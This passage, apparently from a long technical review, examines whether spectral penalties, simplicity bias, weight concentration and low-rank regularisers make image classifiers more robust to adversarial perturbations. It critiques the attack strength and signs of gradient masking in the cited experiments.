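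The team also drew sensitivity maps, which show how much each eigenvalue of the last hidden layer would change if a given pixel changed. In networks with the penalty, the maps showed smoother patterns spread over the whole digit. The perceptron's maps improved in this way even when only its last layer had the penalty and its robustness had not changed, so a smoother map is poor evidence of a more robust network.

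### Whitening the middle layer

In a further experiment, Nassar and colleagues whitened the activations of the second hidden layer:

$$\tilde{x} = R^{-1}(x-\mu), \qquad \Sigma = RR^\top.$$

The matrix R is the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix Σ, a triangular matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by its transpose. After the transformation, every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 1. The network computed μ and R from each batch, and the training step accounted for how both depend on the weights.

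Whitening a layer maximizes its effective dimension, but the whitened perceptron was easier to fool than the ordinary one under both FGSM and PGD attacks, and its sensitivity maps lost their structure. Adding the 1/n penalty to the last hidden layer gave that layer's spectrum a 1/n tail but did not restore robustness.

This rules out a simple rule that more dimensions in any layer make a network more robust, but it is compatible with the narrower claim that 1/n is the best spectrum. However, the smoothness theorem alone cannot explain the damage in a layer of this width. A simpler explanation is that multiplying by R⁻¹ magnifies directions in which the layer hardly varied before.

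### The comparison with Jacobian regularisation

As a benchmark, Nassar and colleagues trained the deeper networks with a different penalty and no constraint on the spectrum:

$$\frac{\beta_J}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\left\|\nabla_{s_n}L\right\|^2,$$

where B is the number of images in the batch, sₙ is the nth image, L is its classification loss and β_J = 0.01. They call this Jacobian regularisation, though it penalises the gradient of the loss and not the Jacobian of a hidden layer. To a first approximation, a perturbation of Euclidean length ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the length of this gradient. The penalty therefore acts directly on what a gradient attack exploits.

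The other penalty gave more adversarial robustness than the spectral penalty in both architectures. Its spectra did not follow 1/n, and a reviewer of Nassar and colleagues' paper observed that they fell considerably faster. On images corrupted with white noise, the gap between the two penalties narrowed, and the spectral penalty did better in the convolutional network. The 1/n spectrum thus compared more favourably on average-case robustness than on worst-case robustness.

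Nassar and colleagues conclude that networks with a 1/n spectrum are robust, but that robust networks need not have one. Their perceptron counts against the first claim, because a 1/n spectrum in its last hidden layer did not make it more robust. Another reviewer of their paper described a 1/n representation as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for adversarial robustness, which fits the results better.

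### How strong the attacks were

There is some reason to doubt the PGD results, because the formula that Nassar and colleagues print multiplies the raw gradient by 0.01 at each step. Over 40 steps, a pixel can move by at most 0.4 times the largest derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel. The attack can therefore use its full budget of ε = 0.1 on a pixel only if that derivative reaches at least 0.25. A confident network has much smaller derivatives on most images it classifies correctly. If the experiments followed the printed formula, PGD may have stopped well short of its budget. A reviewer suggested plotting FGSM and PGD on the same axes, which would have shown whether it did.

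Sigmoid units add to the problem. The slope of a sigmoid is 0.25 at its steepest but only about 0.007 when the unit's input is 5, and every gradient that passes through the unit is multiplied by that slope. The spectral penalty does not keep units out of these flat regions. Small gradients affect FGSM less because it uses only the sign of each derivative, so tiny derivatives matter only if they round to zero. The comparison with Jacobian regularisation has a similar weakness, since a penalty that shrinks the loss gradient also shrinks the steps of this version of PGD.

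One reviewer of the paper by Nassar and colleagues considered gradient masking unlikely, partly because accuracy fell to zero as the attacks grew. This argues against severe masking in the networks with a 1/n penalty, but masking could still have inflated the accuracy measured at smaller budgets. The same reviewer noted that accuracy under Jacobian regularisation stayed high and never reached zero, and asked for larger perturbations to confirm that it would. The published tests include no transfer or gradient-free attacks, and AutoAttack appeared only in the same year as the paper. The penalty also improved accuracy under white noise, which suggests that it did more than mask gradients, since adding noise requires none. However, white noise is a far weaker test than a worst-case perturbation.

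The choice of dataset drew more criticism. Nassar and colleagues used MNIST because its simplicity let them use small learning rates and omit dropout and batch normalisation, but the spectrum of MNIST images differs greatly from that of natural photographs. The meta-reviewer judged their paper borderline, recommended acceptance, and strongly encouraged them to add experiments on natural images, if necessary on a reduced version of CIFAR-10. Other researchers later ran such experiments.

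### Varying the exponent

The closest follow-up comes from Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*. They kept the architectures similar but varied the target exponent, with values from 0.6 to 5. Their penalty is simpler:

$$\beta\,\left|\alpha-\alpha_{\text{target}}\right|,$$

where α is the exponent fitted to part of the layer's spectrum. They tried a weak penalty (β = 0.1) and a strong one (β = 1), and attacked the networks with FGSM and 40 steps of PGD. The units used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. For each architecture, they picked an attack size that roughly halved the accuracy.

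| Network and dataset | Attack size ε | Exponent with the best accuracy on unperturbed images | Exponent with the best robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 0.05 | About 3 | Robustness rose with α |
| Three hidden layers, MNIST | 0.05 | About 2.4 | About 2 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.1 | Lower values, without a clear peak | No clear peak |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Below 1 | About 3 |

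In three of the four cases, networks with a steeper spectrum and a lower effective dimension were more robust. Gerum and colleagues count the convolutional MNIST network as an exception that is most robust when α is near 1, but its robustness curves had no pronounced maximum.

The one-layer result conflicts most directly with the original study. Both studies used 2,000 hidden units, MNIST and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Nassar and colleagues found that flattening the spectrum improved robustness. Gerum and colleagues found that a weak penalty left robustness unchanged when it targeted the ordinary network's own exponent, and improved it when it targeted a higher exponent, which corresponds to a steeper spectrum. The experiments differ in the type of hidden unit, the use of batch normalisation and the form of the penalty, any of which could account for the disagreement.

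The newer experiment also has weaknesses. Its one-layer network reached only 93% to 95% accuracy on unperturbed digits, which is low for MNIST. Training lasted 50 epochs with 2,500 images per batch, or about 1,200 weight updates, so the networks may not have finished learning. The printed PGD formula again uses the raw gradient, although FGSM gave qualitatively the same results. On CIFAR-10, the attack size was 0.01, about a third of the standard 8/255.

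A strong penalty also tended to produce more robust dense networks than a weak one. Part of the benefit might therefore come from constraining the layer, whatever the target. That could help explain the improvement Nassar and colleagues saw at α = 1, since they did not compare it with other exponents.

Gerum and colleagues suggest that a classifier with ten classes needs only a few relevant features, while a brain performs many tasks and benefits from a richer code. They also distinguish between exponents that a network learns and exponents that a penalty imposes. Networks that perform well might converge on an exponent α close to 1 even if forcing other networks toward that value brings no advantage.

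### The penalty on CIFAR-10

In *Exploring Biologically Inspired Mechanisms of Adversarial Robustness*, Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues (2024) applied the original penalty, with a target of α = 1, to a perceptron with one hidden layer trained on CIFAR-10. The README of their code (*BioInspiredRobustness*, available through Ecosyste.ms) describes their implementation as a modified version of the 2020 regulariser. They expected to reproduce the gain in robustness but did not.

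To compare networks of different accuracy fairly, they attacked only the images that each network had classified correctly. They recorded the share still classified correctly at each attack size, and the length of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network on each image. Under FGSM and 10 steps of PGD, the network with the spectral penalty did about as badly as the one with ordinary training. It did worse than the ordinary network under random noise, the reverse of the MNIST result, and had the lowest test accuracy among the networks trained end to end.

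With the penalty, the layer's spectrum followed a power law closely on CIFAR-10 images, though the fitted exponent was further from 1 than expected. The spectrum was completely flat for white noise, so the penalty had not made the power law a general property of the layer.

Two other penalties, an L2 penalty on the weights and a penalty on the Jacobian of the hidden layer, worked better. Both increased robustness and produced steeper spectra than ordinary training. The most robust network learned its hidden layer with a local rule, in which units compete to respond to each image and receive no error signal from the classifier. Its spectrum was also a power law, steeper than that of the images, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was the lowest of the five networks. Holzhausen and colleagues attribute part of its robustness to implicit weight regularisation, because the local rule keeps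 the weights bounded.

Their PGD attack used ten steps of ε/10, which reach the edge of the budget only if every step is in the same direction. A stronger attack could lower all the accuracies, but it is unlikely to reveal a benefit that this one missed. The architecture is a more serious limitation. Fully connected networks classify CIFAR-10 poorly, which is why Gerum and colleagues left them out of their CIFAR-10 experiments. The result does not show how the penalty would affect a good convolutional classifier.

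An earlier CIFAR-10 experiment had found no clear link either. When Schaeffer and colleagues combined their covariance penalty with one on the Jacobian, the Jacobian penalty had no visible effect on accuracy under PGD, in contrast to the MNIST results. They did not trust this finding, because computing the full Jacobian took too much computation and they had penalised the sums of its columns instead.

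There appears to be no published test of the 1/n penalty on ImageNet, on a modern residual network or under AutoAttack. *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning* (2024) reports more robust ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, but the "spectral" in its title refers to the largest singular value of a Jacobian. Its penalty limits how strongly the representation can respond to a small input change and sets no target for the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

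## The case that relying on few features creates vulnerable directions

A second argument for spreading variance, which does not depend on a 1/n spectrum, is that a classifier that combines more features should be harder to fool. If a classifier's answer depends on only a few directions in the input, an attacker can change the answer by moving the input along them. In partial support of this argument, experiments have found that trained networks often leave useful features unused, and that concentrating a layer's weights in a few directions makes a network more sensitive. Neither finding shows that a layer with a flatter eigenspectrum is more robust.

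### Why more features can help

Suppose an input has n coordinates, and each one equals m for class +1 and −m for class −1. One classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate, and another uses the sign of the sum. The margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. For a classifier that takes the sign of w·x, the ℓ2 margin is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂, which gives

$$\frac{m}{1} = m \ \text{ for one coordinate,} \qquad \frac{nm}{\sqrt{n}} = m\sqrt{n} \ \text{ for the sum.}$$

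With 100 coordinates and m = 0.1, using all of them instead of one raises the margin from 0.1 to 1. The smallest attack on the sum shifts every coordinate by 0.1, which gives a Euclidean length of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1.

This advantage disappears under an ℓ∞ attack, which limits the change to each coordinate separately. An attacker who can shift one coordinate by 0.1 can shift all 100 by 0.1. The sum is 100 times larger than a single coordinate, but the attacker can also change it by 100 times as much, so the ℓ∞ margin is m for both classifiers. No other classifier can do better, because a shift of m in every coordinate turns inputs from both classes into the same vector of zeros.

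Noise complicates the comparison between the classifiers because it cancels out when many coordinates are added. The table gives the accuracy of both classifiers when each of 100 coordinates is 0.1 or −0.1 plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Attack | First coordinate only | Sum of 100 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.15 | 31% | Nearly 100% |
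| ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | 69% | Nearly 100% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.15 | 31% | Nearly 0% |

Using more coordinates helps against ℓ∞ attacks smaller than m and hurts against larger ones. Nassar and colleagues tested the 1/n penalty with ℓ∞ attacks, so a larger ℓ2 margin would not by itself explain the improvements they found.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest features that fit the data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. A "linear" coordinate needs one threshold, while a "slab" coordinate needs several because the two classes occupy alternating bands along it.

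They proved a theorem for data with d coordinates, of which one is linear, one is a slab and the many others are pure noise. The linear coordinate is 1 for class +1 and −1 for class −1. The slab coordinate is 0 for class −1, and 1 or −1 at random for class +1. Either coordinate alone identifies the class. The network has one hidden layer of k rectified linear units, and gradient descent adjusts only the weights into that layer. With high probability, after a fixed number of steps, every unit has a weight of about 2/√k on the linear coordinate. Its weight on the slab coordinate is smaller by a factor of roughly √d and has barely changed since training began.

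A symmetry in the data causes this. The linear coordinate always has the same sign as the class, so each training step pushes its weight in the same direction. The positive and negative values of the slab coordinate almost cancel, so its weight hardly moves.

By the theorem, the network leaves a useful feature unused, but the loss of robustness is small in this case. An ideal boundary that used both coordinates would have an ℓ2 margin of about 1.12 instead of 1. The loss grows with the number of unused features. Shah and colleagues note that, for data with one linear coordinate and d − 1 slab coordinates, a classifier that averages over all of them has a margin on the order of √d, while the margin of a network that uses only the linear one does not grow with d.

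They trained networks on such data, with one linear coordinate and 49 slab coordinates. To see which coordinates mattered, they shuffled some of them between inputs. Shuffling all 49 slab coordinates did not affect how well the networks separated the classes, while shuffling the linear one reduced it to chance. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when the linear coordinate was missing. In a further experiment, noise limited the linear coordinate to 95% accuracy, while each slab coordinate allowed 100%. The networks still used only the linear coordinate and reached about 95%.

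The same thing happened with images. Each image had an MNIST digit at the top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard convolutional architectures classified the pairs almost perfectly from the digit alone. Replacing the photograph made no difference, although one architecture reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

This dependence on one feature made the networks easy to attack. Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations, which are single changes that each fool a network on many inputs. For the 50-coordinate data, the perturbation used 99.6% of its ℓ2 budget on the linear coordinate. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks had nearly the same universal perturbation, which would explain why such attacks transfer between architectures.

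Adversarial training helped only partly. In a dataset with ten simpler and ten more complex slab coordinates, a classifier using all 20 could withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to about 0.62, while one using only the ten simpler coordinates could withstand up to 0.30. Adversarially trained networks reached 100% robust accuracy at perturbation budgets up to 0.25 by combining several of the simpler coordinates. At budgets of 0.30 and above, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

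On the digit-and-photograph images, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from almost zero to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still did not use the photographs, and they count this as a failure to reach the best possible robustness. (One column in their results table, as labeled, implies that the networks did use them, but its heading is probably wrong.) But a budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and perturbations that large could make the photographs useless for classification. A network that depends on one feature can be very robust if that feature has a large margin.

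### Dependence on a low-dimensional projection

In artificial data the features are known in advance, but in real photographs they are not. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, therefore define simplicity bias without naming features. Let P project an input onto a subspace of k dimensions, far fewer than the input has, and let P⊥ project onto everything perpendicular to it. A network f has the bias if

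$$f(Px_1 + P_\perp x_2) \approx f(x_1)$$

for any two inputs, and if a separate network trained only on P⊥x classifies accurately. The first condition means that f depends on few directions, and the second that the remaining directions also contain useful information.

Morwani and colleagues' main theorem covers any data in which the coordinates are independent within each class and exactly one of them separates the classes linearly, with a gap of at least 1 on either side of zero. If training an infinitely wide network on such data converges, then under some technical conditions every hidden unit depends only on that coordinate. They call the resulting network a maximum-margin classifier, where the margin is the smallest correct output score when the weights have a fixed size, rather than a distance in input space. A network with the largest possible margin in this sense can therefore still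 have a decision boundary close to some inputs.

A further theorem on adversarial perturbations covers very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. The first coordinate of each input is γ or −γ, and the other d − 1 coordinates are each ±1 for class +1 and 0 for class −1. If d is large enough and γ lies between 7 and a small multiple of √d, changing the first coordinate by less than 2γ can flip the network's answer for any input. Another classifier could have an ℓ2 margin on the order of √d. For ℓ∞ attacks, however, the sign of the first coordinate alone gives the best possible margin, γ, while the other coordinates alone allow only 0.5.

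Morwani and colleagues trained a small network with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 features that a frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, produced for each image. The images came from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that they also used in a two-class version, and from Waterbirds, which contains photographs of water birds and land birds. They set P to the subspace spanned by the leading singular directions of the small network's first weight matrix. They then mixed pairs of images by combining the part of one image's features inside P with the part of the other's outside it.

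| Dataset | Dimensions of P | Ordinary accuracy | Mixed inputs, label of the part inside P | Mixed inputs, label of the part outside P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |

The predicted class depended almost entirely on one to ten of the 2,048 directions. The scores were less stable, changing by 25% to 34% on average, so the other directions still had some influence.

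A low-dimensional P does not by itself indicate weakness. Any linear classifier for two classes depends on exactly one direction, including the sum of 100 coordinates, which has the largest possible ℓ2 margin in the earlier example. The evidence for a bias is that networks trained on the remaining directions also reached high accuracy, as the definition's second condition requires, so the first network had left useful information unused.

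Morwani and colleagues used this result to build an ensemble. They trained one network, removed its leading directions from the data, trained a second network on what remained, and averaged the two networks' scores. On the two-class Imagenette data, the network with fewer errors shared about 79% of them with the other network, compared with 96% for two independently trained networks. The ensemble was also more accurate than one made of two independently trained networks when the team added Gaussian noise to the ResNet-50 features.

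Robustness to this noise is a much weaker property than robustness to a gradient attack. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of 2,048 features has a length of about 45σ, but it typically moves the features by only about σ along any one direction. An attacker using a perturbation of the same length could move the features the full 45σ along the direction that matters most. The test also added noise to the features, not the images, so it doesn't measure how easily a change in pixels can alter those features.

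### Concentrated weights

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, study concentration in a network's weights, which makes the network easier to compress. If a few units hold most of a layer's weight, engineers can remove the others, and if a few singular values dominate a weight matrix, they can replace it with a low-rank matrix. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, so a perturbation along the leading direction is multiplied by the largest singular value.

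Concentration increases the largest singular value if the overall size of the weights stays the same. Suppose a matrix has 100 singular values and a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 10. Each value is 1 if all 100 are equal, but if four are equal and the rest are zero, each of the four is 5. The matrix then makes a perturbation along any of those four directions five times as long.

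For an h × h matrix W, Barsbey and colleagues derive a lower and an upper bound on the largest singular value, ‖W‖₂:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h\epsilon^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F \;\le\; \|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\;\|W\|_F.$$

Here k is the number of dominant singular values, ε is the share of the total that the others contribute, and β measures how unequal the dominant ones are, with 0 meaning they are all equal. In the example with four equal values, the lower bound is exactly 5. The upper bound is 25, which is looser than the simple limit of 10 set by the Frobenius norm. The lower bound supports the argument more strongly because it shows that concentration must increase sensitivity, while a higher upper bound only allows it to increase.

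The bound for a whole network is the product of the upper bounds for its layers, corrected for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. It gives an upper limit on how much an attack can raise the loss. In a small network trained to separate low from high MNIST digits, this limit was about ten times the measured increase, but the two were strongly correlated (0.947) as the rank of the layers varied.

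The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. The table shows results for two pretrained image transformers fine-tuned with a penalty that concentrates weight in fewer units. The attack was Auto-PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size.

| Penalty strength | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy | 92.0% | 92.6% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 82.9% |
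| ViT on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 38.3% | 36.2% | 36.9% | 21.9% | 12.3% | 11.1% |
| Swin on SVHN, ordinary accuracy | 88.9% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 88.0% | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| Swin on SVHN, robust accuracy | 38.4% | 36.0% | 35.7% | 32.6% | 15.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results, on photographs of house numbers, are especially clear because robust accuracy fell by 30 percentage points while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern under AutoAttack and Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

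Barsbey and colleagues also checked the mechanism by training a one-layer MNIST network with a penalty on the sum of the singular values while holding the Frobenius norm fixed. As the singular values became more concentrated, adversarial perturbations lined up more closely with the leading directions and moved the representation further. Concentration also made networks vulnerable to universal perturbations. Scaling up the weights made networks less robust to ordinary attacks but did not make them vulnerable to universal perturbations.

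Adversarial training with the usual budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 raised accuracy under attack overall, but this robust accuracy still fell as the weights became more concentrated. The same effect appeared when the team froze a network trained on CIFAR-100 and fitted a new linear read-out for CIFAR-10.

Low levels of concentration did not always reduce robustness. A weak version of a standard sparsity penalty slightly improved the robustness of a ResNet-18, probably because it also shrank the weights. A penalty that made individual weights sparse, without favouring whole units, could offset the damage under ℓ∞ attacks. The harm therefore depends on which weights are sparse and on their overall size. Researchers who regularise representations towards low rank draw the opposite conclusion, that concentration improves robustness.

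### From features and weights to the eigenspectrum

These three studies measure which input directions a network uses and how its weights are distributed, but neither quantity determines the eigenspectrum of a layer's activations. The wave code described earlier depends on a single angle, yet its participation ratio is about 68 with α = 1 and 1,000 frequencies. In the margin example, the best classifier uses all 100 noisy coordinates, but their participation ratio is only about 3.9 because a change of class shifts them all together.

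The ensemble experiment separates how many directions a real network's representation has from how many its classifier uses. The ResNet-50 features, and therefore their eigenspectrum, stayed the same throughout, so the representation gained no directions. Robustness to noise improved because the classifier used more of the existing ones.

Weights and activations can even move in opposite directions. If a layer multiplies its inputs by W, the covariance of its activations, before any nonlinearity, is

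$$\Sigma_{\text{out}} = W\,\Sigma_{\text{in}}\,W^\top.$$

Suppose the inputs have a variance of 25 in one direction and 1 in another. A layer that stretches both directions by 3.6 leaves the participation ratio at 1.08. A layer with the same Frobenius norm that stretches the first direction by 1 and the second by 5 makes the two variances equal, which raises the participation ratio to its maximum of 2. The second layer has more concentrated weights, a higher effective dimension and greater sensitivity to small perturbations. Whitening may have made the perceptron of Nassar and colleagues easier to fool in the same way.

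## The case for low-dimensional representations

The opposing view is that a layer should confine its variance to a few directions, because the rest carry fragile detail that an attacker can exploit. A regulariser that lowers the rank of a layer's activations raised measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its largest gain shows clear signs of gradient masking. A separate experiment manipulated how selectively units respond to single classes, rather than dimension itself. Networks with more selective units had lower-dimensional early layers and withstood gradient attacks better.

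### Why minor directions might help an attacker

Sanyal, Kanade and Torr (2018), in *Learning Low-Rank Representations*, argue that an attacker has fewer ways to affect a network's output if the network zeroes out irrelevant directions in its representation. Leavitt and Morcos describe the same concern in terms of an "attack surface", which is larger if many units respond consistently to small input changes, because an attacker can use all of them.

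A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose a layer has 101 activations. For class +1, the first has mean 1 and the other 100 each have mean 0.05. For class −1, the signs are reversed. Every activation has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of about 1.25, along the line between the two class means, and 100 eigenvalues of 0.0025. Suppose an attacker can shift each activation by up to 0.1.

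| Read-out | Average score for class +1 | Average score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all 101 activations | 6 | −4.1 |
| Position along the leading direction | 1.25 | 0.65 |

Both read-outs classify nearly every unperturbed image correctly. The attack lowers the plain sum by 10.1, because each of the 100 weak activations can move by twice its average value. Projecting onto the leading direction gives the first activation 20 times as much weight as each of the others, so the attack lowers the score by only 0.6 and the answer stays correct.

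The argument holds only if the low-variance directions are the ones vulnerable to attack. Variance across images does not show this, because how far a pixel change can move the activations along a direction depends on the Jacobian. The projection must also be applied when the network processes the attacked image.

Other papers apply similar reasoning to the images themselves. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) reports that training on low-rank images helped against PGD attacks on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses low-rank structure in images to certify robustness.

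### The low-rank regulariser

Sanyal and colleagues wanted the activations of a chosen layer to lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the layer has units. They revised the work in 2020 under the title *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*.

Constraining the rank directly is impractical. The activations of all the training images form a matrix as large as 50,000 by 16,384, and decomposing it at every training step would take far too long. Working on one batch at a time does not solve the problem, because the activation matrix for a batch of 128 images has rank at most 128, whatever the rank of the full matrix.

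Low-rank weights do not guarantee low-rank activations either, because the nonlinearity can raise the rank. In their example, rectification turns a matrix of rank 1 into one of rank 2:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

When the inputs to a real layer's nonlinearity were cut to rank 100, the output activations had full rank, and their top 100 singular values explained only 94% of the variance.

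Their solution is to train an auxiliary m × m matrix W of rank r, and a shift b, alongside the network. The training loss gains two terms, λ₁L_c + λ₂L_N, where

$$L_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|W^\top(a_i+b)-(a_i+b)\right\|^2, \qquad L_N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\,1-\|a_i\|\,\bigr|.$$

Here aᵢ is the representation of the ith image, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each term. Training then works as follows:

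1. The layer passes its activations to the next layer unchanged. A side branch computes Wᵀ(a + b), which is a low-rank reconstruction of the shifted activations.
2. The reconstruction loss, L_c, measures how much the reconstruction misses. Its gradient improves W and b, and also pushes the network's own weights towards activations that W can reproduce.
3. The norm constraint, L_N, pulls the length of every activation vector towards 1.
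4. Every ten iterations, a rank projection replaces W with the closest matrix of rank r, by keeping only its r largest singular values.

If W projects exactly onto the r leading directions and b cancels the mean, L_c equals the sum of the eigenvalues after the rth. With r = 1, the loss is 0.1 for the earlier two-unit layer, whose eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. Halving every activation would cut the loss to 0.025 without changing the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. The norm constraint is meant to prevent this.

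The rank projection is the step that takes the most computation. For a layer of 16,384 units, W has 268 million entries, so Sanyal and colleagues use the Nyström method, which samples 2r columns and the matching rows, decomposes that small block and extrapolates to the full matrix. They trained for 350 epochs and switched the regulariser on after the first 50.

W and b are discarded after training, so the finished network has the same architecture as an ordinary one and contains no projection. Training with the regulariser keeps the activations of training images near a subspace, but the network does not remove the part of an attacked image's representation that falls outside that subspace.

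They also tested a network that does project at test time, using a linear bottleneck layer of rank r in each position where the regulariser would act. This design is much closer to the example with 101 activations. The bottleneck did not improve robustness. In the 2018 experiments, it took about twice as much adversarial noise to make half of the answers wrong in regularised networks as in either the ordinary or the bottleneck network.

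Sanyal and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from training, because a bottleneck multiplies the gradients passing back through it, whereas the regulariser only adds to them. They may be right, but if limiting the rank with a bottleneck does not help, low rank alone is not enough to produce the improvement they measured.

### What the regulariser changed in the spectrum

To measure dimension, they computed the share of variance that the r largest singular values of the activation matrix capture:

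$$\mathrm{VR}_r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2}.$$

Their "effective rank" is the number of components at the elbow of this curve, after which more components add almost nothing. This differs from the entropy-based effective rank defined earlier.

In the penultimate layer, the elbow was at 10 components on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with or without the regulariser. Both datasets have ten classes. If a network maps all images of a class to nearly the same point, the representations cluster around ten points, which span at most ten dimensions. The regulariser removed most of the small amount of variance beyond the tenth component.

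The unregularised network's penultimate layer was therefore already low-dimensional, and any measure dominated by large eigenvalues would change little. The target rank for this layer was 100, ten times the unregularised network's elbow. Sanyal and colleagues found that the exact target mattered little, because training always produced an effective rank below it.

There was more room to reduce dimension in an earlier layer, just before the last block of a ResNet-18. This layer has 16,384 activations, and when only the penultimate layer was regularised, more than 1,000 components were needed to explain 99% of its variance. Only the network in which this layer was also regularised, with a target rank of 500, had a reasonably low-rank structure there.

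The regulariser also moved class information into the leading principal components. On the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, a linear classifier using only the first five principal components of a ResNet-50's penultimate layer reached 72% accuracy with the regulariser and 48% without it. With all 2,048 activations, the figures were 78.1% and 75.6%. On the 100 finer classes, which the network had not learned to separate, accuracy was lower with the regulariser (48%) than without it (52%).

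### Results under attack on CIFAR-10

The main test used 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and no adversarial training.

| Network | Regularised layers | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 31.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Penultimate | 78.5% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 26.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Penultimate | 31.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Penultimate and before the last block | 37.6% |

The ResNet-50 result would be extraordinary if it were correct. It is higher than the 73.71% scored by the best network on RobustBench, and the regularised ResNet-50 also kept 95.4% accuracy on unperturbed images.

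The gains do not correspond to the change in dimension. Regularising the penultimate layer, where the elbow was already at 10, added 47.5 percentage points to the ResNet-50 but only 4.6 to the ResNet-18. Regularising the layer of 16,384 activations, where the spectrum changed much more, added another 6.3 points.

The ordinary networks kept 31.0% and 26.7% accuracy at a budget that leaves the ordinary network on RobustBench with 0.0%. The networks are not identical, but a difference this large suggests that the attack missed many adversarial perturbations even without a regulariser. The ResNet-18 gains therefore show that the regularised networks were harder for this attack to fool, but not necessarily that they were more robust.

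### Signs of gradient masking

Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that the low-rank constraint might cause gradient masking, so they added transfer attacks, which they computed on the unregularised network and applied to the regularised one. They argue against masking on the grounds that regularised networks did better under every kind of attack they tried. But the direct and transfer results for the same regularised ResNet-50, when compared, suggest gradient masking.

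| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under direct PGD | Accuracy under transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 76.6% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 23.6% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10/255 | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16/255 | 17.8% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20/255 | 16.5% | 11.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the direct attack did much less damage than the transfer attack, although it should have done more. The direct attack could have used any perturbation that the transfer attack found within the budget, so it must have missed an adversarial perturbation on at least 21.7% of the test images at 8/255 (78.5 minus 56.8) and at least 56% at 20/255.

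In the direct results, raising the budget from 8/255 to 20/255 also lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, although perturbations of the larger size are often plainly visible. According to Athalye and colleagues, one sign of masked gradients is that an attack does not improve with a larger budget.

The regularised ResNet-50's true robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore at most 56.8%. It could be far lower, because transfer attacks are weak. The perturbations exploit one network's features, and another network may use different ones. A useful control would be to attack an ordinary ResNet-50 with perturbations made for another ordinary ResNet-50. If the attacked network also kept about half of its accuracy, the 56.8% would not be evidence of robustness.

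On CIFAR-100, the order is normal at small budgets but reverses at 16/255 and 20/255. The regulariser's benefit also nearly disappears. At 8/255, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 21.8% and the regularised one 23.6%, a gain of 1.8 points, compared with 47.5 points on CIFAR-10. The attack had not converged in these tests either, since increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 at 20/255 cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 19.4% to 7.6%.

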